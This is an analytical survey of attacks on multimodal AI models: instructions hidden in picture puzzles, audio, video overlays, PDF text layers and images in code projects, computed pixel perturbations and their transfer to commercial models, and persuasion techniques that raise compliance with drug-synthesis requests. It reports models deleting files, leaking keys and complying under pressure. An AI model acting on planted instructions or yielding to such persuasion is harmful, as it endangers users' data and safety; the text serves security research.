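An attacker can also give an instruction in pictures, without any written words. In 2025 the chip company NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested rows of small pictures that form a rebus. In one example from NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI*, a printer, a waving person and a globe stood for "print hello world", and the model wrote a program that prints "hello world". Other rows stood for commands to read or delete a file. A filter that looks for suspicious text in an image can't detect these instructions, because they are put into words only when the model interprets the pictures.

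Schneider describes a related attack by Lee and colleagues, who wrote instructions into a mind map. The words are visible, but developers train models to interpret and summarise this kind of diagram.

NVIDIA's *How Hackers Exploit AI's Problem-Solving Instincts* describes the team's next experiment, a picture puzzle in which the letters of an instruction to delete a file were scrambled across a four-by-four grid of tiles. The researchers gave the picture to Gemini 2.5 Pro in a setting where it could run commands on a project's files. The model rearranged the letters, identified secrets.txt as the likely target, and deleted it. This is a case of cognitive hacking, since developers reward models for solving visual problems and a model that has solved one may then act on the answer.

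NVIDIA attributes the rebus attack to early fusion, in which a model such as Meta's Llama 4 processes text and image tokens together from the first layer. But NVIDIA also describes Llama 4 as having the usual encoder and projection, and it did not compare early-fusion models with others. This kind of attack may only require a model that can solve puzzles, in which case it would extend to most capable models.

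The sliding-tile experiment also may not represent an attack by a stranger. In its written reasoning, Gemini treated the puzzle as the user's own request, which was a natural reading because the user supplied the picture. Somebody who sends an assistant a puzzle that spells out a command might want it carried out, although deleting a file without first asking is hard to defend. A more demanding test would put the puzzle on a web page that an agent visits while doing something else. NVIDIA describes this scenario as the most immediate risk but gives no success rate for it. The company calls its findings a proof of concept but also says that attackers can exploit the weakness in production systems today. Its demonstrations, on one model in a controlled setting, better support calling the findings a proof of concept.

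### Speech

A spoken instruction is no harder to produce than a written one, and anyone within range of a microphone can give one. A text filter can check the words if the system transcribes them first, but there may be no transcript when the language model processes the audio directly.

The earliest spoken jailbreaks ran existing text jailbreaks through a speech synthesiser. Schneider cites one, VoiceJailbreak, and says it works because safety training is often weaker for voice than for text. *Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) placed forbidden requests inside a story and used a speech synthesiser that follows directions about delivery to read it aloud. It reports a success rate of 98.26%, far above its text-only comparisons, in tests on models that included Gemini 2.0 Flash.

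That figure combines the effects of the story, the delivery and the switch from text to sound. Sound alone probably explains little of it, since refusal rates for plain speech and text were similar in *VoxSafeBench*. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also no longer current in January 2026.

A third party could also use sound for an indirect injection. Schneider gives the example of background audio in a conference call that inserts instructions into the system transcribing the meeting. Most of the hidden-audio experiments in that survey use sounds computed for the attack rather than intelligible speech. One of them succeeded about 87% to 88% of the time across ten models, even when the researchers played the sound through a loudspeaker in a room. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) also uses computed changes that a listener would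 not notice. There is less evidence on ordinary speech from a third party, and much of the concern about it comes from the parallel with pictures.

### Video

Cameras expose a model to any text in view. Schneider describes an experiment from January 2026 in which researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, placed signs with printed text in view of robotic vehicles' cameras. The models controlling the vehicles treated the text as instructions. The researchers reported high success rates for the attacks in driving, drone landing and aerial tracking. When Schneider wrote in March 2026, little research had appeared specifically on video.

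Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *MMAligner*) have since tested it systematically in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026). They collected 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies, most of them 30 seconds long, and asked four models questions such as whether there was bleeding, whether a needle was still inside the patient and how skilfully the surgeon was working. They then added a line of text giving a false answer in a corner of the video, styled as a readout from an automatic detection system. The line appeared in the first frame only, the last frame only, the first half of the clip or all of it. The researchers repeated every condition three times, and the table gives the share of correct answers.

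| Model | No injection | First frame | Last frame | First half | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% |

Longer exposure did more damage in every model. Surprisingly, though, a false line in the last frame alone brought o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, down from 65% to 39%. At 25 frames a second, a surgeon watching the screen could easily miss that frame. The drop may be partly because the model samples only some of the video's frames, which would give each one far more weight than a human viewer does.

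The researchers studied bleeding more closely, using ten clips with bleeding and ten without. The false line misled models both when it reported bleeding that was absent and when it denied bleeding that was present. When it reported bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on the clips without bleeding fell from 70% to 3%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model was repeating the text rather than merely being confused by it. Disguising the false line as a reading from the operating equipment made it less effective against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered correctly 93% of the time with the disguised version and 77% with the conspicuous one. The disguise made no difference to o4-mini-high, which scored 50% either way.

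These overlays are false labels, like the note on the apple, rather than instructions. They are an example of the hostile data that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns about. Trusting them can be reasonable, since a readout on an operating-room screen is normally true. A better model would compare the text with the video and report the conflict. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally warned that the text did not match the picture.

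To find out where the models went wrong, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues asked them to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of any blood before giving a verdict. With the false line on screen, the models made mistakes in these intermediate steps too. Accuracy fell most for flow and quantity and held fairly steady for colour. The researchers conclude that the injection disrupts perception and not only the final answer. That is possible, but the written steps could look the same if a model had already accepted the false line and wrote its assessments to agree with it. Reasoning in steps raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. With ten clips and three runs, o4-mini-high's drop amounts to about four answers.

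An attacker would have to get between the camera and the model, such as by compromising the network connection. Someone in that position could also tamper with the video in other ways, so secure connections matter as much as more robust models. The researchers ran the experiment in February 2026 on model versions from 2024 and 2025. Gemini was the only family in which they tested two generations, and the newer model did much better. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 52 percentage points with the full-length overlay and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 30, which is still too large a loss for use in the operating room.

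### Newer agents, a picture in a code project and an invisible problem

Instructions in an image can go unnoticed without being disguised if nobody opens the image. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed an attack called Ghostcommit on 11 July 2026. The attacker proposes a change to a software project that adds a PNG image containing written instructions and a text file of project conventions that directs coding agents to the image. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains that a human reviewer may read the code and skip the image.

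The attack begins once the project has accepted the change and a developer asks an agent for an unrelated feature. The agent reads the conventions, opens the picture and follows the instructions in it. It copies passwords and keys from a private file into the new code, in a disguised form that reviewers and automated scanners may miss. If the code is public, the attacker can then collect the passwords and keys.

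According to a news post by Hyrax (2026), the researchers tested eleven combinations of coding tool and model, and the tool mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet copied the secrets when it ran in Cursor and Antigravity. In Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, it read the same conventions but refused, with the explanation that leaking secrets would be inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried in it. Malwarebytes attributes the difference to the software around the model, which determines which files to load, which conventions to trust and what safeguards to apply.

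This complicates the other results. Nagaraja and colleagues sent pictures straight to a model, and Clusmann and colleagues added only a short request, so neither experiment measured what a finished product would do with the same input. The product might be safer, like Claude Code, or it might give the model tools and standing permissions that let a wrong answer lead to theft. A success rate for "Claude Sonnet" is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the tool.

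In November 2026, Howard tried a gentler approach on two current assistants, Claude and Codex (*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, 2026). A PDF file can contain a text layer for software to extract, and this layer need not match the page a person sees. Howard prepared two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical when printed, each with five problems and an optional challenge. In the second version, the text layer also contained a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0, and several requests addressed to an AI solver, including one to identify its maker and version and another involving a cryptographic signature. Howard gave each file to each assistant in a new session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

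Both assistants solved the problems on the ordinary quiz. On the altered quiz, both ignored the requests about identity and signatures but solved the sixth problem, correctly finding t = 3 and t = 8. Claude noted that this problem was not on the printed page and said it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to an AI as content, not instructions, but still solved the problem.

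The assistants' behavior can be defended. Howard had asked for complete answers, the equation was harmless, and both answer sheets disclosed where the extra problem came from. But Codex had adopted the rule a security engineer would recommend, and that rule did not cover this case. The sixth problem was one more item of the kind the user had asked about, so it could enlarge the task without looking like an instruction to an AI. For an agent that pays invoices, the equivalent would be an extra line on the invoice.

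A text filter could have read this hidden content, unlike lettering in a photograph, but it would have found only a quadratic equation. Howard ran each assistant once on each version and did not control how either assistant processed the file. The four resulting answer sheets are too few to establish a failure rate. However, they come from assistants in use at the end of 2026, whereas the larger experiments with text in pictures and video, which do provide rates, all used models from 2025 or earlier.

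## Experiments with computed changes to pixels and sound

An attacker can search for a perturbation, a set of thousands of barely visible changes to a picture that together push the model towards a chosen output. The attacker does not have to write anything in the picture.

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leave My Images Alone*, set up the search in the usual way, although their purpose was to protect photographs. Write x_v for the picture, x_p for the user's text and d for the perturbation, which has one number for every colour value in the picture. The attacker picks a target output made of the tokens t₁ to tᵣ and solves this problem:

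maximise over d: Σₖ log P(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁, x_p, x_v + d)

subject to: |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The sum is the log-probability of the whole target. The second line keeps the change small. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 means no value can change by more than 8. An attacker who cannot predict the user's question can average the objective over many likely questions.

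With white-box access, a program can compute the gradient of this objective, which measures how a slight change in each value affects the target's log-probability. The program moves every value a little in the direction that raises the log-probability, cuts back any change that exceeds the bound, and repeats.

### Why small changes add up

The simplest component of a network is a linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation changes its total by

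w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

The attacker raises the total as far as the bound allows by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative, so no term cancels another.

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose that every weight has a size of 0.01 and that ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. Each value then contributes only about 0.0003 to the total, but there are a great many of them:

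- Aligned changes add up to 150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47.
- Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically reach √150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.12.

The aligned perturbation is about 388 times as strong as random noise of the same size. A model can therefore handle grainy photographs well but fail on a perturbation that looks like grain. The ratio is the square root of the number of values in the image, so it rises with resolution, reaching about 1,550 for the 896 × 896 images Gemma 3 takes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015).

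Real networks are more complicated. If an encoder cuts the picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each unit in its first layer receives only 768 values, and the same arithmetic gives a shift of about 0.24. A large effect has to build up as later layers combine the patches. Networks also rescale their numbers between layers, which stops totals from growing without limit. Because their units respond non-linearly, the best direction in which to change the pixels varies as the picture changes, so the program takes many small steps.

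A linear unit would also respond more strongly as ε increases, but Shao and colleagues found that 8/255 worked better than smaller or larger bounds. They attribute the decline at larger bounds to overfitting, in which the perturbation fits the practice questions too closely and fails on others. The linear arithmetic explains how an attack can be possible within a small bound, but it cannot predict whether a particular attack will work, especially on a different model.

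Words are harder to search than pixels because there are no small steps between them. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 250,000 has five million possible single-token swaps. The gradient can be used to pick out promising swaps, but each one is a large change, so the program has to test it. For a picture, one calculation gives a useful direction in which to change all 150,528 values at once.

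### The first attacks, on pictures and recordings

Three papers from 2023 applied this method to models that converse about pictures. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan and colleagues blended perturbations into pictures and recordings. When a user asked an innocent question about the file, the model would output the attacker's text or follow the attacker's instruction for the rest of the conversation. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey and colleagues computed pictures that caused several kinds of behaviour, including leaking the user's input. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi and colleagues found that a single picture could make a model comply with many different harmful requests.

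Researchers computed these attacks with white-box access, and the attacks did not transfer well to other models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports that Qi's pictures made other models' output more toxic without fully jailbreaking them. Bailey and colleagues computed pictures on two models at once and still could not show transfer to others.

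For sound, the attacker changes the samples of the waveform instead of pixels. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 samples a second, so 30 seconds of audio has 480,000 values, over three times as many as the picture in the example. The conversion to a mel-spectrogram is a smooth calculation, so a gradient can pass through it. But limiting the change to each sample doesn't reliably keep people from noticing it, because a faint hiss is easy to hear in a pause and inaudible under loud speech.

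An attacker who plays the sound aloud also has to allow for echoes and background noise. The loudspeaker experiment in Schneider's survey showed that this is possible. If a separate recogniser transcribes the audio first, the attacker has to get their words into the transcript, where a text filter can check them.

### Changing what the user's question means

Most computed attacks on pictures change what the model detects in the picture, but the model should still answer the user's question. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues published CrossMPI, an attack that alters only the picture but aims to change how the model interprets the question too. In one test, the user asks about cutlery, and the attacker wants the model to respond as if asked which animal is in the picture, and to answer "sheep".

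CrossMPI relies on the fact that the question and the picture first combine inside the language model. Earlier attacks adjusted the picture until its embedding resembled that of a target. Yang and colleagues instead target the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the language model computes at each layer. They search for a perturbation that brings the hidden states for the altered photograph with the cutlery question close to those for a photograph of a sheep with the animal question. The search also directly favors perturbations that make the target answer more likely, and it concentrates the changes around the main object in the picture.

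To find out where in a model the question and picture combine, researchers trained a small classifier at each layer to identify a dog's breed from the hidden state, always using a question that asked which animal was in the picture. They then changed the question without retraining the classifiers. In the middle layers, rewording the question made little difference to accuracy, but replacing "animal" with "plant" cut it by about 25%. This suggests that the question's meaning starts to shape what the model extracts from the picture in those layers.

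Yang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are the best to attack, but their direct test is less convincing than the classifier experiment. Perturbations targeting the middle layers succeeded more often than those targeting the early or final layers on all four of the other models they tried, but only by 0.5 to 3 percentage points. Success rates were around 90% whichever layers they chose. The four models are also closely related, so the results hardly count as independent confirmations.

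CrossMPI succeeded 99.24% of the time on the models used to compute the perturbations. In black-box tests, its success rate averaged 66.36% over six open models and three sets of pictures. The average for four earlier attacks, one of which almost never worked, was 49.09 points lower. The strongest of the four averaged 40.73% in the paper's results table, about 26 points below CrossMPI. The paper's text instead gives that attack 54.57%, which would reduce CrossMPI's lead to about 12 points. That attack also normally alters the user's text, which this comparison did not allow.

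CrossMPI's results varied widely between models. It averaged about 75% on the five of the six models that date from 2023, but 21% on Qwen2.5-VL, the newest, even though Yang and colleagues computed the perturbations used against it on its predecessor, Qwen2-VL. For each target, they reported the result from the source model that worked best, and a real attacker would not know in advance which model that was. They did not test any commercial models.

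The attacker also has to know the user's question, because the search uses the hidden states it produces. An attacker who posts a picture for strangers to find rarely knows what they will ask. Knowing the question is easier when software sends the model the same question with every picture, as a moderation system or a shopping agent might.

It is also unclear whether the model reinterprets the question. Each set of pictures had a single target answer (a sheep, a cat or a phone), and the search optimized directly for that answer. When the model answers "sheep" to a question about cutlery, the perturbation may have made it treat the question as one about animals, or may just have made the word "sheep" very likely. One way to tell would be to compute a perturbation for the animal question without fixing the answer, and check whether the model names whatever animal is in the photograph.

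### Whether computed attacks transfer

In 2024 the evidence suggested that perturbations computed on public models would mostly fail against other models, but in 2026 several teams reported that such perturbations mostly work, even against commercial models.

Schaeffer and colleagues studied more than 40 open models, including 18 they built themselves. They searched for a picture that would make a model give useful answers to a wide range of harmful requests. The search always succeeded on the model it was run on, but the picture had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Searching on eight models together was about as quick as searching on one, and it produced a picture that jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

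Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for cases where attacks would transfer more easily. They took four models with identical starting points, one trained on a single dataset and three on that dataset plus others. A picture computed on the single-dataset model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the single-dataset model itself. Pictures did not transfer at all between two models that differed only in whether the projection had its own stage of training. Strong transfer required an ensemble of models very similar to the target, which nobody outside a commercial developer is likely to have. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that they had tried hard to find transferable attacks and largely failed, but they did not claim that such attacks were impossible.

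The successful 2026 attacks mostly had other goals. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model describe one picture as if it showed the scene in another, the target picture. They counted an attack as successful if a judge model scored the similarity between that description and the model's description of the target picture above 0.5. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) had the same goal. They covered parts of a picture to see which ones most affected an open model's answers, and concentrated the perturbation on those parts. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to make the model give a particular sentence, such as a recommendation to search for a certain website.

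| Study | Attacker's goal | Target models | Success without access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Useful answers to many harmful requests | Open | Little or none, except on very similar models |
| Yang and colleagues | An answer to a different question | Six open | 66% on average |
| Ding and colleagues | A chosen sentence | Four commercial | GPT-4o 74%, GPT-5 53%, Gemini 2.5 81%, Claude 4.5 7% |
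| Nie and colleagues | A description of another scene | Ten commercial | 77% on average |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | A description of another scene | Three commercial | Up to 93% |

Lenient judging is unlikely to explain the result from Nie and colleagues, because two older attacks scored only 2.1% and 0.6% on the same ten models. The success rate does depend on the size of the perturbation. On six of the models, the average fell from 81.4% to 47.7% when the bound was reduced from 16/255 to 8/255. Newer models were not clearly safer. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.20% on Claude 4.6 and 76.50% on Claude 4.7.

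Most of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for a single perturbation that an attacker could add to any picture. They report gains of 23.7% on GPT-4o and 19.9% on Gemini 2.0 over the best earlier attack of this kind.

The difference in goals probably explains most of the disagreement. An attacker who wants a model to describe a market can adjust a photograph until public vision encoders represent it much as they represent a real picture of a market. A commercial model that misreads the photograph in the same way will describe a market, even though its language model and safety training are working normally. A jailbreak has to change how the model responds to requests that have nothing to do with the picture. Ordinary pictures don't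 have that effect, so the attacker has no real picture to imitate and may end up exploiting peculiarities of one model.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why such peculiarities do not carry over. Two networks can learn the same mapping from input to output but represent it internally in different coordinates. An attack on the input can work on both networks because it exploits the mapping they share, but an attack on the internal numbers depends on the coordinates of the network it was made for.

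They illustrate this with two networks that compute the same function, where the second network's internal list of H numbers is a random rotation of the first's. Any attack on the input works equally well on both. But if the attacker computes the best change to the first network's internal numbers and applies it to the second, the change keeps only a fraction R of its effect. R averages zero, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)). When H is 4,096, the typical effect is about 1.2% of the original, and the change is as likely to push the output away from the attacker's goal as toward it.

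Gupta and colleagues argue that for a language model with a separate vision encoder, text is the input but a picture is more like a change to the internal numbers, because it arrives through a projection that differs in every model. Their experiments support this. Text jailbreaks computed on two open models transferred to other models in the suite Schaeffer and colleagues had used, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the target. No two models represented pictures similarly just after the projection. When the researchers bypassed the encoder and projection and optimised the numbers entering the language model, the attacks transferred. They acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and they did not test models that fuse text and pictures early.

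If this is right, attacks on descriptions succeed because they target how the encoder maps pictures to meanings, and all encoders have to learn roughly the same mapping. Nie and colleagues found that the later layers of public encoders represent pictures similarly to the encoders of two open models they attacked. When amplified, their perturbations also showed recognisable outlines from the target scene.

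Even the attack by Ding and colleagues fits this account. It adjusts the photograph to resemble an image of the written sentence and also adds very faint lettering. Its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 22% without the adjustment, and to 54% without the lettering. The attack therefore works mainly by making the encoder represent a photograph as a picture of text.

Specific sentences still seem harder to obtain than false descriptions, at least from Claude. FOA-Attack, an earlier method, made Claude 4.6 describe another scene 50.2% of the time in tests by Nie and colleagues, but made Claude 4.5 give the chosen sentence only 3% of the time in tests by Ding and colleagues. The figures were closer for GPT-5.4 (35%) and GPT-5 (22%). The model versions and judging rules differ, so the difference in goals may not account for the whole gap. Ding and colleagues also counted any similarity above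 0.3 as success, and the average similarity on GPT-5 was only 0.249, so many successes were loose matches. Their results were more precise when the target was a stock answer to a question, "None of the above", which GPT-4o gave almost word for word about 82% of the time.

The search method also affects how often an attack succeeds. Nie and colleagues computed their perturbations on the same three public encoders as an older attack that averaged 36.2%, and doubled its success rate by changing only how the search used them. A better search might therefore also succeed where Schaeffer and colleagues failed. They suspected that a picture can take so many forms that a search easily finds a pattern that works on eight models and no others. By their count, a 512 × 512 picture has about 10 to the power of 2 million possible forms, compared with about 10 to the power of 100 for a 20-token string.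 *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds on this idea by constraining the search to favour features that models share. The goal, as for Schaeffer and colleagues, is one picture that works for many harmful requests on unseen models. None of the success rates for commercial models in the table measure this.

Attackers can cause harm without a jailbreak. In tests by Nie and colleagues, perturbations cut the average accuracy of six commercial models on questions about pictures from 60.7% to 16.1%. They also caused models screening pictures for unsafe content to miss much of it. More reasoning did not reliably help. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with a high level of it, perhaps because reasoning cannot correct the encoder's errors.

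### Photographs that make a model refuse

People can also use perturbations to protect their privacy. Anyone can download an open model and run it over thousands of photographs from social media, asking who is in each one and where they were. In April 2026, Shao and colleagues proposed that people alter their own photographs before posting them. Their tool, ImageProtector, uses the objective given above with a refusal as the target output, so that a model refuses to answer questions about the photograph.

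They tested it on six open models and four sets of pictures, with a perturbation bound of 8/255. When the owner knew the exact question the snooper would ask, the models refused 95% of the time on average. The rate was 91% when the owner could guess only the general topic, and 86% when the owner prepared with generic questions about pictures. With the photograph in the conversation, the models also refused most unrelated general-knowledge questions, so the perturbation blocks the whole conversation rather than hiding particular facts.

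Shao and colleagues adapted two of the 2023 attacks to the same task on one of the models, LLaVA-1.5. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' method produced refusals 51% to 65% of the time, while Qi and colleagues' method produced them 2% of the time. Neither team had designed its method for this task. Shao and colleagues attribute the 2% rate to a search that included no sample questions, so the perturbation did not generalise to the questions people asked.

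The protection has practical limits. Protecting one photograph for one model took between 10 and 46 minutes on a graphics processor. With generic questions, the refusal rate fell from 88% to about 70% as a conversation went on. Simple processing of the picture removed most of the protection. It also made the model somewhat less accurate, but someone scanning photographs in bulk might accept that.

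Shao and colleagues computed the perturbations with white-box access to the models they wanted to block, and left closed models for future work. One perturbation can block several models if the owner includes them all when computing it. In a test with three models and ten photographs, the refusal rates were 90%, 80% and 80%. But a photograph can stay online for years, and a snooper can use a model that did not exist when the owner posted it. The owner's perturbation would therefore have to work on future models, while an attacker's only has to work on a model in use today.

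## Experiments on persuading models with ordinary phrases

People can flatter a model without the public model, graphics processor or expertise needed to compute a perturbation. In 2024 Zeng and colleagues brought everyday persuasion into jailbreak research with *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They listed forty persuasion techniques and used them to rewrite harmful requests, which made models comply more often. But rewriting a request can also change what it asks for, so the higher success rate does not show that persuasion was the cause.

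*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, May 2026) tested the seven principles of persuasion from *Influence*, a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was on the team. To isolate the effect of each principle, the researchers paired a prompt that used it with a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They call the models "parahuman", meaning that the models respond to social influence as people do without being human.

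### The PNAS study

The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. Every prompt asked for help making one of six regulated substances: an anabolic steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, a barbiturate, a benzodiazepine and a chemical used to make other drugs. They ran each combination of the three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt types 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

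An automated judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers that left out key details such as quantities, and full answers. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) describes these as rates of compliance "in some capacity", so they appear to include partial answers.

| Principle | What it relies on | Control | With the principle | Rise in points | Odds ratio |
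|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to experts | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.6 |
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier act | 47% | 83% | 36 | 5.5 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.4 |
| Scarcity | Limited time | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.5 |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% | 19 | 2.4 |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.7 |
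| All seven | | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 | 1.9 |

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. Each pairing had 3,000 conversations that used the principle and 3,000 that didn't, so a rise of about 2.5 percentage points was enough to be significant. Commitment accounted for a third of the total effect. Without it, average compliance would have risen from about 34% to 46%.

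Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, wrote that a persuasive prompt was enough to "more than double the odds" of compliance. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not:

- Control prompts: 0.353 / 0.647 ≈ 0.546
- Persuasive prompts: 0.513 / 0.487 ≈ 1.053
- Odds ratio: 1.053 / 0.546 ≈ 1.93

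So the pooled odds slightly less than doubled. Averaging the table's seven odds ratios on a logarithmic scale gives about 2.1, and an analysis that used a separate baseline for each principle might give a similar figure. That could be where the phrase came from. The bigger risk is that readers will take "odds" to mean "chance". The chance of compliance rose by a factor of 1.45, whereas doubling would have put it above 70%.

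The effect was much larger in the team's preliminary study of GPT-4o mini, an older model that does not reason before answering. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated anaesthetic. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%, an odds ratio of about 5.2. When they added three more insults and two more drugs, the increase fell from 39 percentage points to 28.

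The researchers attribute the smaller effect in the PNAS study to the newer models' reasoning and to the insult being an easier request. The insult cannot explain much of the difference, because compliance with the drug request alone rose from 38.5% to 76.5% in the earlier study. The newer models may well be harder to persuade, but the substances and the wording also changed between the two studies.

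### How neutral the controls were

Most of the pairs differ only in a detail. In the published authority example, two people are standing nearby, and the one who asks is either a stranger or a famous scientist. In the unity example, changing the person asking from a stranger to a sister raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with the steroid request from 6% to 66%, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This is one of the study's 126 comparisons, and the increase is far above the average for unity.

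A closely matched control isn't always neutral. A stranger who walks up and asks how to make a drug may seem suspicious, so the sister may have raised compliance or the stranger may have lowered it. In the reciprocity prompts, the user does the model a favour in both versions, and the persuasive one differs only in saying that the favour took more effort. A small effect there may mean only that effort matters little, because the comparison doesn't test the favour itself.

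The scene itself seems to affect compliance a great deal. All seven controls used the same three models and the same six substances, but compliance ranged from 19% for liking to 57% for social proof. That 38-point spread is more than twice the pooled effect of persuasion.

In the published examples, only the control prompt for commitment consists of the question alone. Models complied with it 47% of the time, more often than with the persuasive prompts for authority (35%), liking (26%), reciprocity (31%) and unity (45%). The experiment does show that a social cue raises compliance within a given scene, which is what it was designed to test. But only the persuasive prompts for social proof, scarcity and commitment also got more compliance than the plain question.

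GPT-4o mini was even more sensitive to supposedly neutral wording. It complied with the drug request 0.7% of the time when asked on its own, but 99.9% of the time with the control prompt for liking, which complimented humans in general and asked for a favour. That left almost no room for compliance to rise when the prompt praised the model instead, and liking was the only principle that made no difference to the drug request.

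Each persuasion principle had one pair of prompts, adapted to six substances. Running a prompt 500 times measures precisely how a model responds to that prompt, but gives little information about other ways to flatter it or claim authority. The number of conversations can therefore make the result seem more general than it is.

The researchers also had to make their prompts subtler for the newer models. They told Dolan that when a model detects a persuasion tactic, "compliance rates plummet", so they disguised the time pressure by placing it among routine details. The results show that some wording of each principle works, but a more obvious wording might fail or backfire.

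### Whether commitment is social pressure

In the persuasive commitment prompt, the model first answers an easier question about a related compound and then gets the real question, while the control has no earlier exchange. Psychologists call this technique foot-in-the-door, and it works on people partly because they want to be consistent with what they have already done. In a model, the first answer might just act as an example to continue from.

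Simply having an earlier exchange is unlikely to be the cause. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine models 60 questions that they often refuse, each seeking a negative opinion about a class of real institutions. Compliance fell in all nine when the model had first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. In the three models used in the PNAS study, it fell from 29.8% to 0.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5), from 46.0% to 11.5% (GPT-5 mini) and from 14.2% to 3.7% (Gemini 3 Flash). In the PNAS study, however, the first answer was the same kind of answer that the user wanted next.

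The reciprocity prompts offer a rough test of whether an example of that kind also works when the user supplies it. In the published steroid example, the user gives the model instructions for the same easier compound that the commitment prompt asks about. Across the study, compliance with the reciprocity prompts was only 24% and 31%, compared with 83% when the model had written the first answer itself. So it seems to matter that the model wrote the example. However, the reciprocity prompts also present the instructions as a favour, which may itself have lowered compliance.

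This still doesn't show that social pressure is the cause. A language model continues the text it is given, so after answering one question of a certain kind, it is likely to answer the next. Refusals seem to persist in the same way. Jordan cites a 2025 study by Singhania and colleagues in which attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but 6.6% of the time in conversations that began with a refusal. That comparison is observational, and the requests refused at the start may have been harder. A better test would attribute the first answer to a different assistant. The effect should then weaken if it depends on the model staying consistent with itself, but stay about the same if the first answer serves only as an example.

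### The judge and the choice of substances

Meincke and colleagues checked the automated judge against two human raters and found a correlation of about 0.73. Dolan reports that the raters read 70 conversations. With a sample that small, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 0.8.

A judge that is consistently too lenient can still correlate strongly with the raters, because correlation only measures whether they order the answers similarly. Leniency that affected both kinds of prompt equally would shift both compliance rates but leave much of the gap between them intact. Random errors would tend to shrink the gap. The judge would be a real problem only if it treated answers to persuasive prompts differently, for instance because those answers sounded more confident. The categories also depend on how specific an answer is, not on whether the chemistry would work, so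 a full answer may not be usable.

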